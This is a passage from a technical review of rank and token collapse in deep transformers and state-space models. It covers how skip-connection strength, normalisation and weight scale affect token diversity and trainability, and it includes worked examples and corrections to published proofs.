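No fixed λ is enough at every depth in the simple post-norm model, because any factor below 1 eventually drives (1 − τ)/τ to zero. If λ² equals the number of layers L, however, the factor for the whole network is

(L/(L + 1))^L,

which never falls below 1/e, or about 0.37. An alignment that starts at 0.1 then stays below about 0.23, however deep the network is.

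Noci and colleagues reached this result in 2022 by shrinking the output of each attention layer instead of strengthening the skip connection. They multiply that output by √(a/L), where a is a constant. Without normalisation, or with post-norm, this has the same effect on alignment as setting λ to √(L/a). Under uniform attention, they proved that the alignment of tokens of equal length approaches a limit below 1, unless they were aligned from the start. For long sequences, their formula simplifies to

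(1 − τ_∞)/τ_∞ = e^(−a) · (1 − τ₀)/τ₀.

With a = 1 and τ₀ = 0.1, the limit is 0.23, as in the table. With a = 4 it is 0.86, so the limit still depends on a. Setting a to zero gives ReZero, an initialisation in which the attention and feed-forward layers contribute nothing at the start of training.

Noci and colleagues proved that the alignment approaches 1 with increasing depth if the scaling factor does not shrink with depth. For these random networks, Dong and colleagues' conclusion that skip connections prevent collapse therefore holds at finite depth but not in the infinite-depth limit. The proof by Noci and colleagues assumes linear feed-forward layers, which leave the alignment unchanged on average, whereas layers with the ReLU function raise it further. In simulations of up to 200 layers, the placement of normalisation made little difference with the 1/√L scaling. Without the scaling,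 pre-norm slowed the rise in alignment.

The square root depends on the value matrices being independent from layer to layer. If every value matrix is the identity, all updates point along the shared direction and their lengths add, rather than their squares. Under uniform attention, each layer then multiplies the part that tokens share by λ + 1 and their differences by λ, so (1 − τ)/τ changes by the factor

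(λ/(1 + λ))².

With 60 layers and λ = √60, the total factor is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the tokens collapse. To keep the factor from vanishing, λ must grow in proportion to L. Training can give the layers related value matrices, so a skip strength of √L protects the tokens at initialisation but doesn't guarantee that they stay apart later.

A strong skip connection also leaves less room for attention. At λ = √60, the input to each layer is at least 7.7 times as long as a typical attention output in the simple model. Yu and Zhang object that most remedies work by reducing the role of attention in this way. They propose subtracting a fraction of the mean token from every token instead. A fraction s multiplies the squared size of the shared part by (1 − s)², so in the simple model the tokens stop aligning when

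(1 − s)² < λ²/(1 + λ²).

At λ = 1, this requires s to be above 0.29. In their simulations, diversity fell to about 0 when they removed a tenth of the mean and settled at about 0.5 when they removed half. Removing the whole mean let them train an 80-layer vision transformer and a 60-layer language model with post-norm about as well as pre-norm versions. The same language model with ordinary post-norm essentially failed to train.

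### A trainability diagram for 60 layers

Giorlandino and Goldt combined their equations for attention, skip connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers to predict which initial settings allow a 60-layer BERT-style network to train. Their diagram has the scale β of the initial query and key weights on one axis and the skip strength of the attention layers on the other. It has three regions:

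- **Entropy collapse.** If β is above √2, the critical value for the first layer, a stronger skip connection cannot prevent this failure.
- **Rank collapse.** If β is lower but the skip connections are too weak, the tokens become nearly identical before the last layer.
- **Trainable.** If β is low and the skip connections are strong enough, the tokens stay distinct and attention remains spread out.

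The boundary at √2 is the same for every depth, but the minimum skip strength rises with depth. In the simple model with value weights of unit scale, λ must be at least 1.5 for 12 layers, 3.6 for 60 layers and 15 for 1,000 layers to keep an alignment of 0.1 from rising above 0.9.

They tested the diagram by training networks for one pass through TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic stories, with 15% of the tokens masked. At a β of about 0.02, they trained 60-layer networks with three skip strengths. The value weights had σ_v² = 0.2, so the factor per layer is λ²/(0.2 + λ²). The table also shows the alignment that attention alone would produce from a starting value of 0.1.

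| Skip strength | Factor per layer | Predicted alignment after 60 layers | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.9998 | Failed |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | Trained |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | Trained |

The feed-forward layers raise these alignments further, so the network with a skip strength of 1.5 probably started with very similar tokens. But at an alignment of 0.95, the relative measure is still 0.22, compared with 0.01 at 0.9998. A network can evidently learn from tokens that differ by about a fifth of their size.

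To test for entropy collapse, Giorlandino and Goldt used networks of 12 layers, with β = 1.8. These were shallow enough for the tokens to stay distinct, so rank collapse could not explain a failure. All of them failed to train properly at skip strengths of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The runs support both boundaries, but they cover few settings and one learning rate, so they don't locate either boundary precisely.

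### A lower bound for any weights

The results so far concern random weights. Arangath Joseph and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers trained weights, for both attention and SSMs with post-norm:

μ(X_K)² ≥ a^K μ(X₀)².

Here K is the number of layers and a is a number below 1 that sets how much μ² may shrink per layer. Let C_M be the largest Frobenius norm of any mixing matrix and S that of any value matrix. The skip strength must satisfy

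|λ| > (a + √a) S C_M/(1 − a).

The worst case for attention is C_M = √N, when every token attends to only one token. For a = 0.9, S = 1 and N = 128, the skip strength must then exceed 209. Uniform attention has C_M = 1, which lowers the threshold to 18.5. However, S = 1 is a generous assumption, since the identity matrix for tokens of 768 entries has a Frobenius norm of 27.7. Using that value for S would raise the worst-case threshold from 209 to about 5,800.

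The theorem also requires the starting tokens to be far enough apart:

μ(X₀)² ≥ a^(−K) · 2|λ|NdSC_M / (λ² − a(SC_M + |λ|)²).

This second condition is much harder to meet. For tokens of length 1, μ² is at most N, while the right-hand side grows without limit as K increases. For any fixed λ, the theorem therefore covers only a limited number of layers. With K = 12, d = 768 and the other values as before, λ must reach about 615,000 before any input qualifies.

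One step of the proof also relies on the false assumption that normalisation divides μ by at most the length of the longest token. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) are a counterexample, because they become identical when normalised. The theorem still holds, because each layer barely changes the tokens' directions at such large values of λ.

That observation leads to a simpler and much stronger bound. Suppose that all tokens have length 1 and no token's update is longer than m. Adding an update of length m to a vector of length |λ| turns it by an angle whose sine is at most m/|λ|. After normalisation, the token has therefore moved by at most √2 · m/|λ|, apart from a change of sign that affects all tokens equally when λ is negative. Over K layers, the relative measure satisfies

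r_K ≥ r₀ − √2 · K · m/|λ|, provided that |λ| > m.

In single-head attention, m is at most the largest singular value of the value matrix, because a weighted average of unit vectors is never longer than 1. For the 12-layer example, a skip strength of 37 gives the same guarantee that the published theorem gives at 615,000. The required strength grows in proportion to depth, as it did with identity value matrices. The bound is still conservative, because it assumes that every update pushes the tokens together as strongly as possible.

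### Two tokens with an adjustable skip connection

Arangath Joseph and colleagues also constructed an example in which the outcome depends on λ. It is a selective SSM with two tokens, no decay and identity matrices for the B and C weights, followed by normalisation. The first token starts at (1, 0) and the second at (u, v), with u above zero. The mixing matrix is

M = [[1, 0], [x₁·x₂, 1]],

where x₁·x₂ is the dot product of the two tokens. Before normalisation, one layer with a skip connection turns the first token into (1 + λ, 0) and the second into

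((2 + λ)u, (1 + λ)v).

The second token's component along the first therefore grows by a factor of (2 + λ)/(1 + λ) per layer relative to its other component. At λ = 1 the factor is 1.5, so the second token turns towards the first and the two become identical. A larger positive λ brings the factor closer to 1, which slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

Once the tokens are close, each layer multiplies μ² by ((1 + λ)/(2 + λ))². Keeping this factor at 0.9 or above requires a λ of at least 17.5. For a close to 1, the required λ is proportional to 1/(1 − a), as in the published theorem. Arangath Joseph and colleagues use the example to argue that this part of their condition cannot be improved in general. The example doesn't justify the much larger λ required by the condition on the starting tokens.

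According to the proposition, μ goes to zero for every λ above −3/2, and the tokens avoid collapse for every λ below −3/2. The proof keeps the first token at (1, 0) at every layer. But when λ is below −1, 1 + λ is negative, so the first token changes sign at every layer. In the table, the second token starts at (0.71, 0.71).

| Layers passed | μ at λ = 1 | μ at λ = −1.25 | μ at λ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
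| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

At λ = −1.25, the second token approaches (1, 0) while the first alternates between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the two are nearly identical after an even number of layers and nearly opposite after an odd number. The token matrix approaches rank one, but μ alternates between values near 0 and √2. This happens for every λ between −3/2 and −1, so the proposition is right about rank in that range but wrong about μ. At λ = −1, the first token becomes zero and normalisation is undefined. Below −3/2, the tokens become perpendicular and the matrix keeps rank two.

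A similar example for time-invariant SSMs also needs correcting. Its mixing matrix is [[1, 0], [2, 1]] and its tokens start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Arangath Joseph and colleagues state that a λ below −2 avoids collapse, but the tokens become opposite for every λ below −1 and identical for every λ above −1. At λ = −3, their cosine is −0.71 after one layer, −0.92 after two and −0.98 after three. Every fixed skip strength for which the normalisation is defined therefore leads to a rank-one matrix, although μ goes to zero only when λ is above −1.

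### Varying λ in pretrained and newly trained models

Arangath Joseph and colleagues varied λ in the pretrained Mamba-2 model from their gate experiment, after removing the gates and giving all layers the same skip strength. The tokens collapsed when |λ| was small, including at λ = 1, the standard skip connection. Larger values of |λ| prevented the collapse, whether λ was positive or negative.

They also plotted the relative measure at the last layer of Mamba-2 and ALBERT against λ. In both models it was very low near λ = 0, even with normalisation, and changed little once |λ| was large. The theorem requires values of λ far above those that prevented collapse, so it gives no practical estimate of the strength a model needs.

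A model can have a high relative measure at large |λ| and still work poorly. As |λ| grows, each layer's own output contributes less, and in the limit a post-norm network returns its normalised input. Changing λ also gives the later layers unfamiliar inputs, as in the earlier experiments on pretrained models.

Negative values of λ gave a higher relative measure than positive ones. Arangath Joseph and colleagues suggest that a negative λ acts like negative feedback. Without feed-forward layers and biases, reversing the sign of every token reverses the sign of a layer's output, so a negative λ is equivalent to a positive one with the layer's update subtracted instead of added. Subtracting the update can remove what attention or recurrence would otherwise add equally to all tokens. With uniform attention and identity value matrices, a λ of −2 halves the ratio of the tokens' shared part to their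 differences at each layer, while a λ of 2 multiplies it by 1.5.

But the higher measure doesn't prove that the token matrix kept its rank, because the tokens may point in opposite directions, as in the two-token example.

Arangath Joseph and colleagues also trained 8-layer transformers from scratch with different skip strengths on an image classification benchmark with ten classes.

| λ | Accuracy |
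|---|---|
| −2 | 38.6% |
| −1 | 35.9% |
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 2 | 38.9% |

Without skip connections, the model did no better than chance. The paper attributes this to rank collapse, but it reports no token similarity for these runs, and removing skip connections can also make a network hard to optimise for other reasons. The sign of λ mattered much less than in the pretrained models. This is expected because random initialisation is equally likely to produce any value matrix or its negative, and training can adapt the weights to either sign.

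In a final experiment, they trained four kinds of model with a separate learned λ for each layer: an ordinary transformer, a transformer with linear attention, Mamba and Mamba-2. On image classification and a recall task, models with a learned λ performed at least as well as those with a fixed λ = 1, and sometimes better. The models had only four layers for the images and two for the recall task, so the results provide little evidence about whether a learned skip strength would prevent collapse in a deep network.

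## Whether models that keep their skip connections still lose token diversity

Most transformers keep a skip strength at or near 1. In random post-norm networks, that strength only delays collapse, yet trained models with many dozens of layers work well. Either skip connections prevent collapse better in trained networks than in random ones, or trained models can work well even when their tokens are very similar. Published results conflict, partly because studies measure different things.

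### Adding the input back preserves exact rank

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* argues that skip connections are enough to prevent rank collapse. It starts from the fact that if a matrix A has less than full rank and B is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, A + B has a higher rank than A with probability one. The exceptions must satisfy polynomial equations whose solution set has zero volume.

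In a transformer, the matrix added to X is not random, because attention computes it from X. The paper therefore extends the argument to the function X + attention(X) with fixed weights. This function is analytic, so the inputs that satisfy such an equation either fill the whole space or have zero volume. One example rules out the first case. Its tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 0), its attention is uniform, and its value matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). Attention adds (0, 0.5) to both tokens, giving (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), which raises the rank from one to two.

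Under the theorem, the rank rises for almost every input of less than full rank. But those inputs have zero volume among all inputs, so the result holds trivially. The exceptions also include the most important case, identical tokens, which stay identical regardless of the weights.

The paper also tested BERT-base, which has 12 layers, on Wikipedia text. With skip connections, the rank started at 64 and stayed at 63.7 ± 0.45 through the last layer. With the skip connections around both the attention and feed-forward layers switched off, the rank fell to 1 by layer 6 for every sentence. But tokens can be nearly identical and still have a rank near 64. For 64 tokens of 768 entries in single precision, common numerical software computes rank by counting the singular values above about 0.00009 times the largest. If the tokens have an alignment of 0.9999 and their differences spread evenly over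 all available directions, the other 63 singular values are about 0.00125 times the largest, so the computed rank is still 64.

### Small weights and layer collapse

A theorem from May 2025 appears to support the opposite conclusion. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* summarises it as showing that skip connections protect against rank collapse only if the weights are also large. A stronger version of the claim attributes this protection to large weights, not skip connections. The theorem itself concerns layer collapse, in which a one-layer attention network produces nearly the same output as the deep one on every input. If every query, key and value matrix has size at most η, the two outputs differ by at most a constant times η times the size of the input.

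The proof removes one layer at a time:

1. With small weights, the output of an attention layer has nearly identical rows, as in the proof of Dong and colleagues.
2. Softmax ignores whatever all tokens have in common. Adding this output to the input therefore barely changes the attention weights of the next layer.
3. The first layer can then go, at the cost of a small error that later layers magnify only by a bounded factor. Repeating this L − 1 times leaves one layer.

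The conditions are strict. For inputs of size 1 or more, the proof requires η to be at most about 1/(HL) divided by the input size, where H is the number of heads and L the number of layers. For 12 layers of 12 heads and inputs of size 1, that limit is 0.007. The proof defines the size of a matrix as its largest absolute entry and assumes that the size of a product never exceeds the product of the sizes. This fails for the 2 by 2 matrix of ones, which has size 1 but whose square contains twos. The argument works if η limits the largest row sum of absolute values instead. With BERT-base's default initial weights, the combined value and output matrix of each head has row sums of about 2, nearly 300 times the 0.007 limit.

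Within that limit, the attention layers do very little. Each layer changes the token matrix by at most Hη times its current size, so the whole network changes its input by at most a fraction

(1 + Hη)^L − 1.

For 12 layers of 12 heads and η = 0.0001, this is 1.4%. A network that returns its input unchanged therefore also has an error proportional to η, so the theorem's bound doesn't show that even one attention layer is needed.

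The sum over paths gives a more informative version. Placing all 144 heads side by side in a single layer, so that each works on the original input, mainly leaves out the contribution of paths through two or more heads. The 9,504 paths of length 2 together contribute at most 9,504 η², or about 0.01% of the input's size, compared with up to 1.4% for the 144 paths of length 1. With small weights, the layers therefore work almost in parallel, and later layers hardly build on earlier ones.

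Layer collapse is therefore a real limitation, but a different one from losing token diversity. When a network almost returns its input, its skip connections keep the tokens about as distinct as they were. Without them, the same small weights would make the tokens more alike. Large weights don't guarantee diversity, even with skip connections. If attention is uniform and the value matrix multiplies every vector by 10, a layer with a skip connection multiplies the tokens' shared part by 11 and leaves their differences unchanged, so the tokens align faster than they would with smaller value weights.

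### How learned weights can decide the outcome

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, worked out which value weights lead to collapse in a simplified network. Every layer has the same mixing matrix M and the same combined value and output matrix W, with a skip connection and nothing else:

X′ = X + MXW.

Consider a pattern across tokens that M multiplies by m, and a direction in the token vectors that W multiplies by h. These are eigenvalues of the two matrices, and each layer multiplies the corresponding part of the token matrix by

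1 + hm.

The value of m is 1 for the pattern in which all tokens are equal, and smaller than 1 in absolute value for every other pattern. In the two-token example with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the difference between the tokens has m = 0.5. As depth grows, the part with the largest factor dominates. The table shows the case where W multiplies every direction by the same h.

| h | Factor for the shared part | Factor for the difference | Limit |
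|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 6 | Same direction |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Same direction |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Opposite directions |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | Opposite after one layer |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | Identical after one layer |

The difference dominates when h is between −4/3 and 0. More generally, Dovonon and colleagues show that tokens converge to a common vector, apart from overall scale, if all eigenvalues of W are positive. If all the eigenvalues lie in [−1, 0), the pattern with the smallest m dominates. Without a skip connection, the factor is hm, so the shared part always dominates.

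Negative eigenvalues prevent tokens from becoming identical, but the matrix still approaches rank one when a single pattern dominates, with some tokens pointing one way and the rest the opposite way. In this model, the matrix keeps a higher rank only if several factors tie for the largest. The analysis also assumes that M has real eigenvalues, but an asymmetric attention matrix can have complex ones, for example when three tokens each attend mostly to the next in a circle.

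Real transformers use different weights in every layer, recompute M for each input and include normalisation and feed-forward layers, so the condition cannot predict their behaviour directly. Dovonon and colleagues tested it by training models with the eigenvalues of W restricted to either [−1, 0] or [0, 1]. They measured the ratio of token differences to the shared part, the average cosine and the effective rank. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, negative eigenvalues made the tokens more diverse on all three measures and positive ones made them less diverse.

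The effect was weaker on ImageNet, where the restriction mainly changed the effective rank in later layers, and in a BERT-style language model, where negative eigenvalues lowered the cosines somewhat but had little effect on the other two measures. One possible reason is that normalisation includes learned scaling weights, which can be negative. In pre-norm models, negative scaling weights reverse the sign of the attention update, so eigenvalues chosen to separate tokens can pull them together.

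### Rank against composition

Small weights preserve token diversity by making each layer change its input less. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off, based on stacks of feed-forward blocks at initialisation. Each block computes h + βf(h), where f is the feed-forward branch and β is its scale. A smaller β has much the same effect as a larger skip strength λ.

The study mostly concerns the rank of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in the input vector affect the output vector. A low rank means the output responds mainly to changes in a few directions. The Jacobian's rank is a different measure from the token matrix's rank, but in a linear feed-forward network the Jacobian multiplies every token, so the resulting token matrix cannot have a higher rank than the Jacobian.

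Each block has the Jacobian I + βJ, where J is the Jacobian of its branch. The product over L blocks is a sum over paths, each going either through or around each branch. Only the branches lose rank, so the important quantity is the branch-to-skip ratio g, the size of βJ relative to I. If g is the same in every block and the branches are independent, paths through k branches together contribute C(L, k) · g^(2k) to the squared size of the Jacobian. With these weights, the average path in a 48-block network passes through 24 branches when g = 1 but only about one when g = 1/√48.

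At small g, the network keeps its rank but behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks whose outputs are added. At large g, more of the signal passes through many blocks in turn, so later blocks can build on earlier ones, but the rank falls. Everett found that the effective rank at initialisation depends on the weight scale, β and the depth L only through the branch-to-skip ratio multiplied by √L. Setting β to 1/√L therefore keeps the rank constant as depth grows, and Noci and colleagues proposed the same scaling for attention.

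Normalisation changes the ratio. With post-norm, g stays constant and the rank falls towards zero. The vectors grow with pre-norm, so g shrinks roughly as 1/√l at block l and the rank levels off. At 384 blocks, the accumulated branch contribution was 14 times the size of the skip path in post-norm and 2.4 times in pre-norm. Normalisation also removes one direction from the Jacobian, but this accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank.

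These ranks correlated with whether the networks could learn to classify CIFAR-10 images. Pre-norm networks kept an effective rank above 20% of their width and trained at every depth and weight scale tested. Post-norm networks fell towards chance accuracy when their effective rank had dropped to 1–2% of their width. Since large weights and great depth cause other problems too, the correlation doesn't prove that low rank caused the failures.

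Everett also compared the vectors produced with one and with two weight matrices per branch. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so with one matrix, every block adds a vector with the same positive component, and different inputs align. A second matrix turns each block's shared vector in a new random direction. After 512 pre-norm blocks, the largest singular direction accounted for practically all of the vectors' squared size with one matrix and 70% with two.

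If the inputs are the tokens of a long sequence, 70% corresponds to a token alignment of about 0.70. The angle formula for random ReLU layers gives the same value for tokens that start perpendicular. Ordinary feed-forward blocks can therefore bring tokens this close at initialisation without attention, even with skip connections. With normalisation, the one-matrix networks started with an effective rank of only about two. Yet their accuracy was within one percentage point of the two-matrix networks' at every depth up to 1,000 blocks. CIFAR-10 is an easy task, so low initial diversity may matter more on harder tasks.

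The drawback at the ensemble end of the trade-off is less certain than the effect on rank. Everett points out that many leading models keep β = 1 and that removing a single deep layer from a trained pre-norm language model often does little harm. Both observations fit the trade-off, but neither measures how much the layers build on one another.

Training can also change the Jacobian greatly. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured the Jacobian from the first layer to the last in complete language models. In OLMo, its effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after 1.41 million steps. In the trained Llama 3.1 8B, it was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. The paper concludes that only about seven directions survive, but the effective rank can also be low when the network amplifies a few directions strongly and still passes the others at a smaller size.

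### Measurements of trained models

In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that pretrained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models kept full rank at every layer while the average absolute cosine similarity between tokens rose. Dovonon and colleagues found that tokens generally became more alike with depth in four vision transformers trained on ImageNet, though the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. They also found that tokens became less alike in a small CIFAR-100 model, and that similarity rose and fell in a BERT-style model.

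The same study measured the effect of each type of layer separately. In all seven unmodified models, attention raised the average cosine and lowered the effective rank, while normalisation raised the effective rank. Attention therefore still tends to make tokens more similar in trained models with skip connections, but other parts of the network can partly offset this.

More recent language models show some of the same signs. *ShiftRAG* (2026) examined Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that the covariance between different tokens generally rose with depth, while the effective rank fell or stayed low, most clearly in the late layers. The effect was stronger in GritLM, a version of Mistral-7B trained for both text retrieval and generation. The effective rank is the better evidence, because covariance also rises when token vectors grow longer, as they do in pre-norm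 models.

Even a very low effective rank need not mean that tokens are alike. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the low rank in the middle layers of language models to a single token. The first token in the sequence can become 1,000 to 10,000 times longer than before, so it dominates the whole matrix. If M is its squared length and R the summed squared length of all other tokens, then

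σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens lie along the first token's line. When M is much larger than R, the matrix is close to rank one even if α is zero.

For example, 128 perpendicular tokens, the first of length 1,000 and the rest of length 1, have a stable rank of 1.0001, but their average cosine is 0 and their relative measure is 0.996. Once normalisation rescales every token to the same length, as pre-norm does before each attention layer, the stable rank is 128.

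Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found this pattern in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token. That token then stayed no more than twice as long as the others, and the normalised entropy of the singular values stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In ordinary models, the token lengths become more equal again over roughly the last 15% of layers, so an oversized first token is a less likely explanation for the low effective rank that *ShiftRAG* reports in late layers.

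Cosine similarity can also depend on whether the first token is included. *OrthoRank* (2025) compared tokens in Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Tokens at positions 91–100 became more similar to the first token across the layers, but their similarity to the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend. Two tokens that each have cosine c with the first must have a cosine of at least 2c² − 1 with each other, so if they had converged closely to the first token, they would also have become similar to each other.

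*Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) tests skip connections more directly, using 48 small vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 3, 6 or 9 layers. The models with skip connections kept a much higher effective rank than those without. In the 9-layer models without them, effective rank fell from about 39.7 after the first block to 11.3 at its lowest point. Two of these eight models reached nearly rank one and chance accuracy, so removing the connections can cause severe collapse but does not always do so.

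Models that stack many mixing layers can also lose rank despite their skip connections. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) trained language models of about 370 million parameters with seven mixing layers in a row and measured the tokens after each skip connection. At the higher of two learning rates, the tokens in the early self-attention layers had a stable rank close to 1 and an effective rank below 10 by step 1,000, shortly before training diverged. The tokens kept much higher ranks in models with Mamba-2 layers in the same positions.

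## What collapse does to training

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Collapse removes the gradient from the query and key weights, which determine how attention mixes tokens, so training can no longer adjust those weights to make the tokens distinct again.

### Why query and key gradients vanish

Attention gives token i the output oᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector of token j. Raising the score of token k by a small amount δ moves this output by

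δ · Mᵢₖ(vₖ − oᵢ),

which is a step towards vₖ. If all tokens are identical, their value vectors are too, and oᵢ already equals vₖ. Changing where a token attends then changes nothing, so the gradient of the query and key weights is zero.

When tokens are only nearly identical, this gradient contains two factors that shrink in proportion to the differences between them. One is the difference between value vectors in the formula above. The other is the difference between keys, because a component shared by all keys does not change the softmax output. Halving the differences between tokens therefore cuts the gradient to about a quarter.

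Noci and colleagues proved in 2022 that the expected squared gradient of the query and key weights is zero when all tokens are identical and attention is uniform. The second assumption adds little to the first, since identical tokens have identical attention scores. They also suggest that the gradient vanishes for any rank-one token matrix, but the tokens (1, 0) and (3, 0) form such a matrix and have different value vectors, so the gradient need not vanish.

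For random tokens with alignment τ, they calculated how strongly a layer's output O depends on its weights:

E‖∂O/∂W_Q‖² ∝ (1 − τ)², E‖∂O/∂W_V‖² ∝ 1 + (N − 1)τ.

With 128 tokens, raising τ from 0.1 to 0.99 makes the query derivative 90 times smaller and the value derivative about 3 times larger. The value weights can therefore still learn, but if the tokens are identical, changing these weights moves every token by the same vector.

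The first layer usually receives distinct tokens, so its query and key gradients are not zero, and a few training steps might restore diversity in later layers. Noci and colleagues tested this by training post-norm translation models with 6 to 24 layers. The deeper models started with more closely aligned tokens, which were harder to separate through training.

Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, can compensate for gradients that are small but not zero because it divides each weight's gradient by its typical size. Plain gradient descent doesn't do this. A six-layer post-norm model scored 31.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, when trained with plain gradient descent and 35.4 when trained with Adam. When Noci and colleagues removed normalisation, scaled the layer outputs by 1/√L and adjusted the softmax temperature to balance the query and value gradients, plain gradient descent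 reached 35.7.

### Distinct tokens under uniform attention

The query gradient can also vanish when the tokens differ. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated it without assuming uniform attention. As before, q is a token's squared length and p the dot product of two different tokens, both divided by d. Y₂ and Y₃ are the sums of the squared and cubed weights in a row of M. For untrained networks, their derivation leads to

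‖∂L/∂W_Q‖² ∝ βσ_v² · q(q − p)² · (Y₂ − 2Y₃ + Y₂²),

where L is the loss. The published formula has pY₂² in place of (q − p)Y₂² in the last term. That version gives a negative squared length when tokens are perpendicular and one of them receives all the attention.

The factor (q − p)² is zero for identical tokens, which matches the result of Noci and colleagues. The last factor depends only on the attention weights. It approaches zero as the sequence gets longer if β is below the critical scale β_c, because each score affects a vanishing share of the attention. With 1,024 tokens and uniform attention, the gradient is one-sixteenth of what it is when two tokens share all the attention. The last factor is also zero when one token receives all the attention, since small changes in the scores then have no effect on the weights.

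This seems to leave no good starting point, because the network suffers entropy collapse above β_c. Giorlandino and Goldt resolve this problem with skip connections, which carry a non-zero gradient to the token embeddings in the first backward pass for any β. The resulting updates break the symmetry the calculation assumes, in which all tokens have the same length and all pairs of tokens have the same cosine. The formula then no longer applies, and the query and key weights can start to learn.

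### The best a collapsed model can do

Since a collapsed language model makes the same prediction at every position, its best option is to predict each word in proportion to its frequency, which gives a loss of

−Σ f log f,

where f is the frequency of each word among the targets. Wang and colleagues proved that a nearly collapsed model can improve on this by at most 2‖W‖₂ μ(X)/√N, where W is the matrix that turns the final tokens into predictions.

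They also proved that all weight gradients in the collapsed layers, including those of the value weights, vanish once the predictions match the word frequencies. At each position, the loss pushes the prediction towards the correct word. When the tokens are identical, only the sum of these pushes over all positions affects the weights, and that sum is zero when the predictions match the frequencies.

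Under a causal mask, a collapsed model can vary its distribution between texts only according to their first token, because all positions hold the same vector and the first position never receives information from later ones. The first token gives little information about the word frequencies in the rest of the text.

Measurements by Wang and colleagues fit this limit. They trained 48-layer post-norm language models with about 180 million parameters. After collapse, the loss stayed close to the value calculated from word frequencies across the whole training set. The value calculated from each sequence's own word frequencies was a worse match.

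### Growing tokens and shrinking gradients in post-norm models

When these models collapsed, the gradient reaching their early layers also shrank. Normalisation divides a token by s, the root mean square of its entries, and the backward pass divides the gradient by s as well. In a post-norm model, this affects every route to the earlier layers, including the skip connections. If s is 2 at twenty successive normalisations, the gradient becomes about a million times smaller, unless the attention and feed-forward layers enlarge it. In a pre-norm model, the skip connection bypasses the normalisation.

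Wang and colleagues measured both effects. Their model trained stably for 40,000 steps at a maximum learning rate of 0.0006, but at 0.0008 it collapsed at about step 2,644. The tokens grew sharply before normalisation, and in most layers this outweighed the enlargement by the attention and feed-forward layers. Within about ten steps, gradients in the early layers had dropped by orders of magnitude. The smaller gradients explain why the model had trouble recovering, but Wang and colleagues could not explain what triggered the sudden collapse.

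The work on *KiteNorm*, from November 2026, links growing tokens to collapse in other post-norm models. Its theorem states that normalisation multiplies the gradient by at most

‖γ‖_∞/σ(z),

where σ(z) is the standard deviation of the token's entries before normalisation and ‖γ‖_∞ is the largest of normalisation's learned scaling weights. This is only an upper bound for one step, so it shows how gradients can shrink but not that they must.

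In a 12-layer post-norm model with a high learning rate of 0.01, token alignment rose towards 1 early in training while the variance of the token entries grew, and the model then diverged. Multiplying the output of each attention and feed-forward layer by a small enough factor reversed both trends before the model could diverge. The smallest factor tested was 1/(2L), or 1/24 for 12 layers, which has the same effect in a post-norm model as a skip strength of 24. The experiment doesn't establish whether growing variance causes collapse or the reverse.

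*KiteNorm* combines this scaling with a second normalisation at the input of each sub-layer and an extra loss term that penalises variance above 1. In 48-layer models, it reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 19.1, compared with 20.2 for a strong pre-norm model and 24.8 for ordinary post-norm. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the best perplexities were 14.9 for KiteNorm and 15.5 for pre-norm. KiteNorm's gradients shrank no more with depth than the pre-norm model's.

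In 24-layer post-norm models with the variance penalty, reducing the scaling factor from 0.05 to 0.01 raised perplexity from 24.4 to 26.2 at the same learning rate. However, the model with a factor of 0.05 diverged at twice that learning rate.

The study also found token alignment rising towards 1 in a 12-layer model that normalises both the input and the output of each sub-layer but leaves the skip connection untouched. The output normalisation includes a learned shift, which adds the same vector to every token. Some of the rise may therefore come from this shared vector rather than from a loss of differences between tokens.

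### Collapsing a network on purpose

In *Force without transmission* (October 2026), Hofmann and Mäder tested whether a collapsed network can recover. They trained small pre-norm language models with 12 layers (about 9 million parameters) or 24 layers (about 11 million). They held the skip strength λ at 1 for the first 1,500 steps, then lowered it gradually to 0.02 by step 3,000. The threshold for collapse was a centred stable rank of 1.5 in the last layer. All the 12-layer networks kept their rank when the final λ was 0.03, so the boundary between keeping rank and collapsing was narrow.

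Across two rounds of experiments, 18 networks settled into collapse. In the first round, their loss was 7.55–7.63 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), 1.73–1.94 nats above that of healthy networks. A model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequencies has a loss of 7.64 nats. Attention was almost uniform, with an entropy of 0.94–0.99 of its maximum, compared with 0.65–0.69 in healthy networks. None of the 18 recovered in 4,000 further steps without treatment.

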